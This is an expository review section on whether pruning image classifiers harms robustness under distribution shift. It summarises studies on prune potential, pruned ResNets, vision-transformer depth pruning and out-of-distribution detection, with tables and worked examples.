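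## Are units that look spare on familiar data also spare under shift?

Self-challenging trains a network to use cues it would otherwise ignore. Networks with standard training may also hold such cues, in weights or units that contribute little to decisions on familiar pictures. If so, a developer who removes those weights or units because they look unnecessary could make the network less accurate after a shift.

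Units that look spare on familiar data can be necessary under shift. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the units that respond to fur add 4 to the margin of "cat" over "dog", the units that respond to ear shape add 0.5, and everything else subtracts 2. The margin is 2.5, and removing the ear units lowers it only to 2. Now suppose noise hides much of the fur and reduces its contribution to 1.8. The full network still has a margin of 0.3, but removing the ear units lowers it to −0.2 and changes the label.

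Researchers test this by using only familiar data to choose what to remove, removing it, and comparing how much performance drops on familiar and shifted images. Most remove individual weights rather than whole units and then retrain the network, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence about ablation tolerance.

### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, define a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights that one can remove without raising its error by more than a margin δ:

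P = max (1 − ‖c‖₀/‖θ‖₀), subject to error(pruned) − error(intact) ≤ δ.

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, c is a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each one removed, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. They set δ at 0.5 percentage points. Unlike prunability, which is based on training loss, prune potential can be measured separately on any set of labelled test pictures.

They trained each network fully, then repeatedly removed a share of its weights and retrained it with the original schedule. One method removed the smallest weights anywhere in the network. Another removed the filters with the smallest weights in each layer, along with the feature maps those filters produce. The table gives prune potential in percent. The last column averages over many corruptions at severity level 3 of 5.

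| Network and training pictures | What they removed | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8 | 63.6 |
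| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7 | 13.5 |

Prune potential fell in every case, but by very different amounts. On ordinary pictures, VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wide ResNet, could both lose 98% of their weights. Under corruption, VGG16 needed 19.1% of its weights instead of 2%, almost ten times as many, while WRN16-8 needed 4.3%, about twice as many. Two networks that can lose the same share of their weights on familiar data can therefore differ greatly in how much they can lose after a shift.

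Results also differed widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. For the ResNet-20, the accuracy curve under JPEG compression closely followed the curve for ordinary pictures. Under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, prune potential was close to zero, so removing almost any share of the weights lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

Some of this decline would occur even if pruning left effective robustness unchanged. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, accuracy on the new pictures falls by 1.62 points for each point lost on ordinary pictures. A pruned network that loses 0.5 points on ordinary pictures should therefore lose about 0.8 on the new ones, which exceeds the margin. This does not explain the results for noise, because accuracy under Gaussian noise dropped noticeably at every level of pruning, even where ordinary accuracy held steady.

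Pruning preserved much of how the network made its decisions. When Liebenwein and colleagues added noise to the test images, a pruned ResNet-20 matched the predictions of its unpruned parent more often than a separately trained ResNet-20 did. They also blanked out all but the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the parent's decisions. The pruned networks still classified these images confidently, unless pruning had been extreme, but the separately trained network did not. So a pruned network can match its parent's decisions closely and still be less robust.

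They then added nine types of corruption to the training and retraining pictures and tested on others. The share of weights the ResNet-20 could lose returned to about 85%, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures better predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. For some of the test corruptions, however, that share was still much lower or varied widely between runs. The test corruptions also resembled those used in training. For example, the training set included impulse and shot noise, and the test set included Gaussian and speckle noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect worse results for quite different corruptions, and they advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

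### Losses behind a steady average

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the classes and pictures on which pruned networks do worse even when average accuracy barely changes. They trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for each level of pruning, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. They also listed the pictures for which the most common label from the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones.

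| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for light pruning are probably mostly chance. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes should pass the test even if pruning affects them all equally. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly changes what a network computes, produced a similar 58 significant classes and changed the labels of 2,019 pictures. At 90% pruning, the counts are far above these levels, and the classes that lost accuracy lost much more on average than the others gained. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of uneven loss when they kept random subsets of units.

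The pictures whose labels changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test pictures. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 pictures without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Among the affected pictures, 43.6% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Wrong or inadequate labels were also more common among the affected pictures (20.1% against 8.9%), so some of the apparent losses from pruning were on pictures with no clear right answer.

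Pruned networks also did worse under shift. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 40.1% lower than that of unpruned networks under shot noise, 7.7% lower under brightness changes, and 5.3% lower on ordinary pictures. These are relative falls, so 30% accuracy under shot noise would drop to about 18%. Pruning thus did little extra harm under brightness changes but a great deal under noise, as in the study by Liebenwein and colleagues. It also reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A's unmodified photographs.

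Hooker and colleagues infer that much of a network's apparently excess capacity helps it classify unusual pictures. This fits the example of the ear units, although the researchers did not examine which cues the removed weights carried.

### Pruned networks that gain robustness

Some pruned networks do better than unpruned ones on corrupted pictures. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, using five networks and removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. The methods fall into three groups:

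- Traditional methods either prune a trained network once and fine-tune it, or prune gradually during training. Both reduced accuracy under corruption, especially at high levels of pruning.
- Rewinding methods alternate between full training and pruning. After each round, they return the learning rate, and in one version also the remaining weights, to an early point in training. They moderately improved accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted pictures.
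- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They start with random weights and search for a subset that classifies well when the rest are removed. They gave the largest gains under corruption, even when ordinary accuracy was slightly lower.

If accuracy rises on corrupted data but not on ordinary data, that is good evidence of higher effective robustness. But the methods that prune at initialisation do not test whether parts of a trained network that look spare really are, because they prune before training. They produce a different classifier, which may use different cues.

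*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) gives a similar reason not to blame sparsity itself. Dynamic sparse training keeps many of a network's connections switched off during training and changes which ones are active. The study reports that networks trained this way can consistently outperform fully connected ones under corruption when 10% to 50% of the connections are missing. A network that learns with few weights may never come to depend on the others.

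Pruning after training can also leave robustness intact. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned weights, filters or channels in trained CIFAR-10 networks and then fine-tuned them. They list "no negative impact" on corruption robustness among their main findings, and their abstract describes a substantial improvement. Their procedure is close to the traditional one, so the choice between traditional and newer methods cannot explain all the disagreement.

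### What could reconcile the findings

Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that earlier studies found pruning harmed robustness because they used unsuitable methods or networks that were too small. The first explanation fits Hooker and colleagues, who pruned gradually during training, but not Liebenwein and colleagues, who essentially used a rewinding method by keeping the current weights after each round of pruning and repeating the original learning rate schedule. Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute those results to network size, because the harm was greater in smaller networks. Yet VGG16 could lose as many weights as WRN16-8 without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures, but far fewer on corrupted ones, so spare capacity on familiar data is not a sufficient explanation either.

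The amount of retraining may matter more. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, as in the rewinding experiments, removing over 90% takes 11 rounds (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). When the weights are kept from round to round, the final network has had about 12 full training runs, while the unpruned networks in the comparison had one. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate could improve robustness without any pruning. An unpruned network with the same number of runs would be a fairer baseline.

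Studies also summarise robustness differently. Diffenderfer et al. and Mitra et al. average accuracy over all corruptions, whereas prune potential allows only a small loss on each one. Suppose pruning raises accuracy by 2 points on 12 corruptions and lowers it by 3 points on three types of noise. Average accuracy over all 15 rises by 1 point, but the prune potential for each type of noise is below that level of pruning. Both results would be correct, but a developer who expects noisy images should care more about the losses.

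Frequency tests support the idea that pruning methods differ in which disturbances they handle well. Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of various frequencies to test images and measured the error of a small convolutional network with 80% of its weights removed. Initialisation methods lowered the error by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies, while traditional methods raised it by 10 points at others.

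Some of the results also depend on how much of the network was pruned. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that both traditional methods did more damage as more weights were removed, and that the gains from initialisation methods held up better at high pruning levels in larger networks. But Liebenwein and colleagues found losses under noise even after light pruning, so a general limit on pruning would not have prevented those losses.

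Data augmentation has the most consistent effect. Adding corrupted images to the training data restored much of the prune potential, probably because weights that help with noisy images then also reduce the training loss. A pruning method that measures this benefit is less likely to remove those weights, and retraining can compensate for the ones it does remove. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined rewinding with AugMix, which does not use the distortions in CIFAR-10-C. A wide ResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, over two points better than an unpruned ResNeXt-29 with the same augmentation. The networks also differ in design, so this result shows that a heavily pruned network can be highly robust, but not that pruning caused the advantage.

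Another approach uses pictures from several sources to choose what to remove. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that there is little research on pruning for unseen kinds of pictures, and proposes keeping the weights whose gradients agree across the training sources. This could protect cues that work in every source, but it requires training pictures that already vary in the relevant way.

### Whole layers in newer models

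Vision transformers offer a more recent test with much larger parts. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, scored each layer by how little it changes its input:

S = 1 − average cosine similarity between input and output.

A layer that passes on its input unchanged scores 0. The layers were ranked using 512 ImageNet images, and those with the lowest scores were removed without retraining the rest of the network.

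On ordinary ImageNet pictures with the original readout, models varied widely in how well they tolerated losing blocks. DINOv2, a 40-block transformer pre-trained without labels, kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten blocks. ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, fell from 80.3% accuracy to 3.3% after losing four. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, tolerated roughly twice as many removals.

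Viespoli and Nanni then trained new readouts for 12 other datasets, including plankton, tree bark and medical images. Removing 40 of DINOv2's 80 sublayers (two per block) left a median of 98.0% of the unpruned network's accuracy. The sublayers that looked spare on ImageNet were therefore largely spare on very different images too, provided the readout was retrained.

Two of the datasets had a further shift between training and testing. The plankton test pictures came from a different instrument, and the satellite test pictures showed different regions. Pruned versions of DINOv2 and SwinV2, another transformer, beat the unpruned versions in most cases. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that pruning did not do disproportionate harm under shift in their experiments. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they compared pruned and unpruned networks only after the shift and did not measure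 whether pruning did more damage there than before it. They also trained each readout for only five passes through the data, and pruned networks often won on datasets without a shift too, so some of the gains may reflect undertrained baselines. DINOv3, a newer transformer that learned from a much larger one, lost accuracy at every level of pruning they tested.

Sometimes removing layers helps only after a shift. In *TAPIOCA* (2026), networks learned to predict the values of mathematical functions. Removing layers brought no benefit when the test functions' coefficients came from the training range, but it reduced the error when they came from a much wider range. A layer can therefore be useful on familiar inputs and harmful on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the ear units. But these networks were not image classifiers, and the best layers to remove depended on the size of the shift.

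### Removing bits from an internal code

Schoots and Cope also found that removing part of a network could help without retraining. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels. The first network turned a picture into a code of 64 to 512 bits. The second had to use the code to pick the original picture from a set of 3, 5, 10 or 20.

They scored each bit by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

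where p is the share of pictures for which the bit is 1. A bit that is 1 for half the pictures has an entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 for only 1% of them has an entropy of 0.08. A rarely active bit usually tells the second network little, so it might seem spare. Schoots and Cope suspected that such bits could also be unreliable. If a certain tree appears in one training photograph, a network may learn that photograph's exact pixels instead of how to recognise the tree elsewhere.

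They removed a bit by fixing it at 0.5, halfway between its two possible values. They tested 51 pairs of networks on five other datasets and dropped CIFAR-100 and a set of product photographs because accuracy did not fall on either. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing up to a quarter of the bits.

| Bits removed | CIFAR-10 | Bowel tissue | MNIST | Plant leaves |
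|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |
| Random | +2.5 | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

High-entropy bits clearly mattered more under shift than on familiar pictures, at least on MNIST and the leaves. The evidence that low-entropy bits hurt accuracy under shift is weaker. Removing them helped more than removing random bits on MNIST, but only slightly more on leaves, and on tissue it hurt accuracy while removing random bits helped. The advantage on MNIST was also mostly in the easier tasks. With five pictures to choose from, removing about a quarter of the bits raised accuracy by 22.2 points when they were low-entropy and 9.5 points when they were random. With 20 pictures, the changes were +0.7 and −0.6 points.

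The results also varied widely between networks. The gain of 3.0 points on leaves has a standard deviation of 23.7, so for 51 independent networks the standard error is about 3.3 points, larger than the gain itself. Schoots and Cope report that every change in the table is statistically significant, probably because they treated several measurements of the same network as independent. They also could not explain why removing bits improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, since they had found no overfitting. Without an explanation for that gain, it is hard to attribute the gains under shift to removing unreliable features.

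### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Pruning can also help a network recognise that a picture is unfamiliar. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, rank weights by their contribution to the output and compute a familiarity score from only the largest contributors. The many smaller contributions make the score vary more on unfamiliar pictures, so leaving them out separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures more clearly.

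For example, suppose a detector accepts a picture as familiar if it scores above 8, and unfamiliar pictures score 6 on average. If their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, the detector wrongly accepts 31% of them. If pruning reduces the standard deviation to 1, the detector accepts only 2%.

*Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) reports that DICE cut the rate of such mistakes by up to 12.55% compared with an earlier method, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Classification accuracy on familiar pictures did not fall. In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) choose which weights and units to remove based on how sensitive the network is to each one, which they measure by averaging gradients over the training pictures. They report large improvements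 over existing detectors.

Flagging a picture as unfamiliar is a different task from labelling it correctly. A detector can correctly flag every foggy cat as unfamiliar even if the network labels all of those cats as dogs. Small weights can therefore add unwanted variation to a familiarity score and still, as in the pruned ResNet-50s, help a network label noisy pictures.
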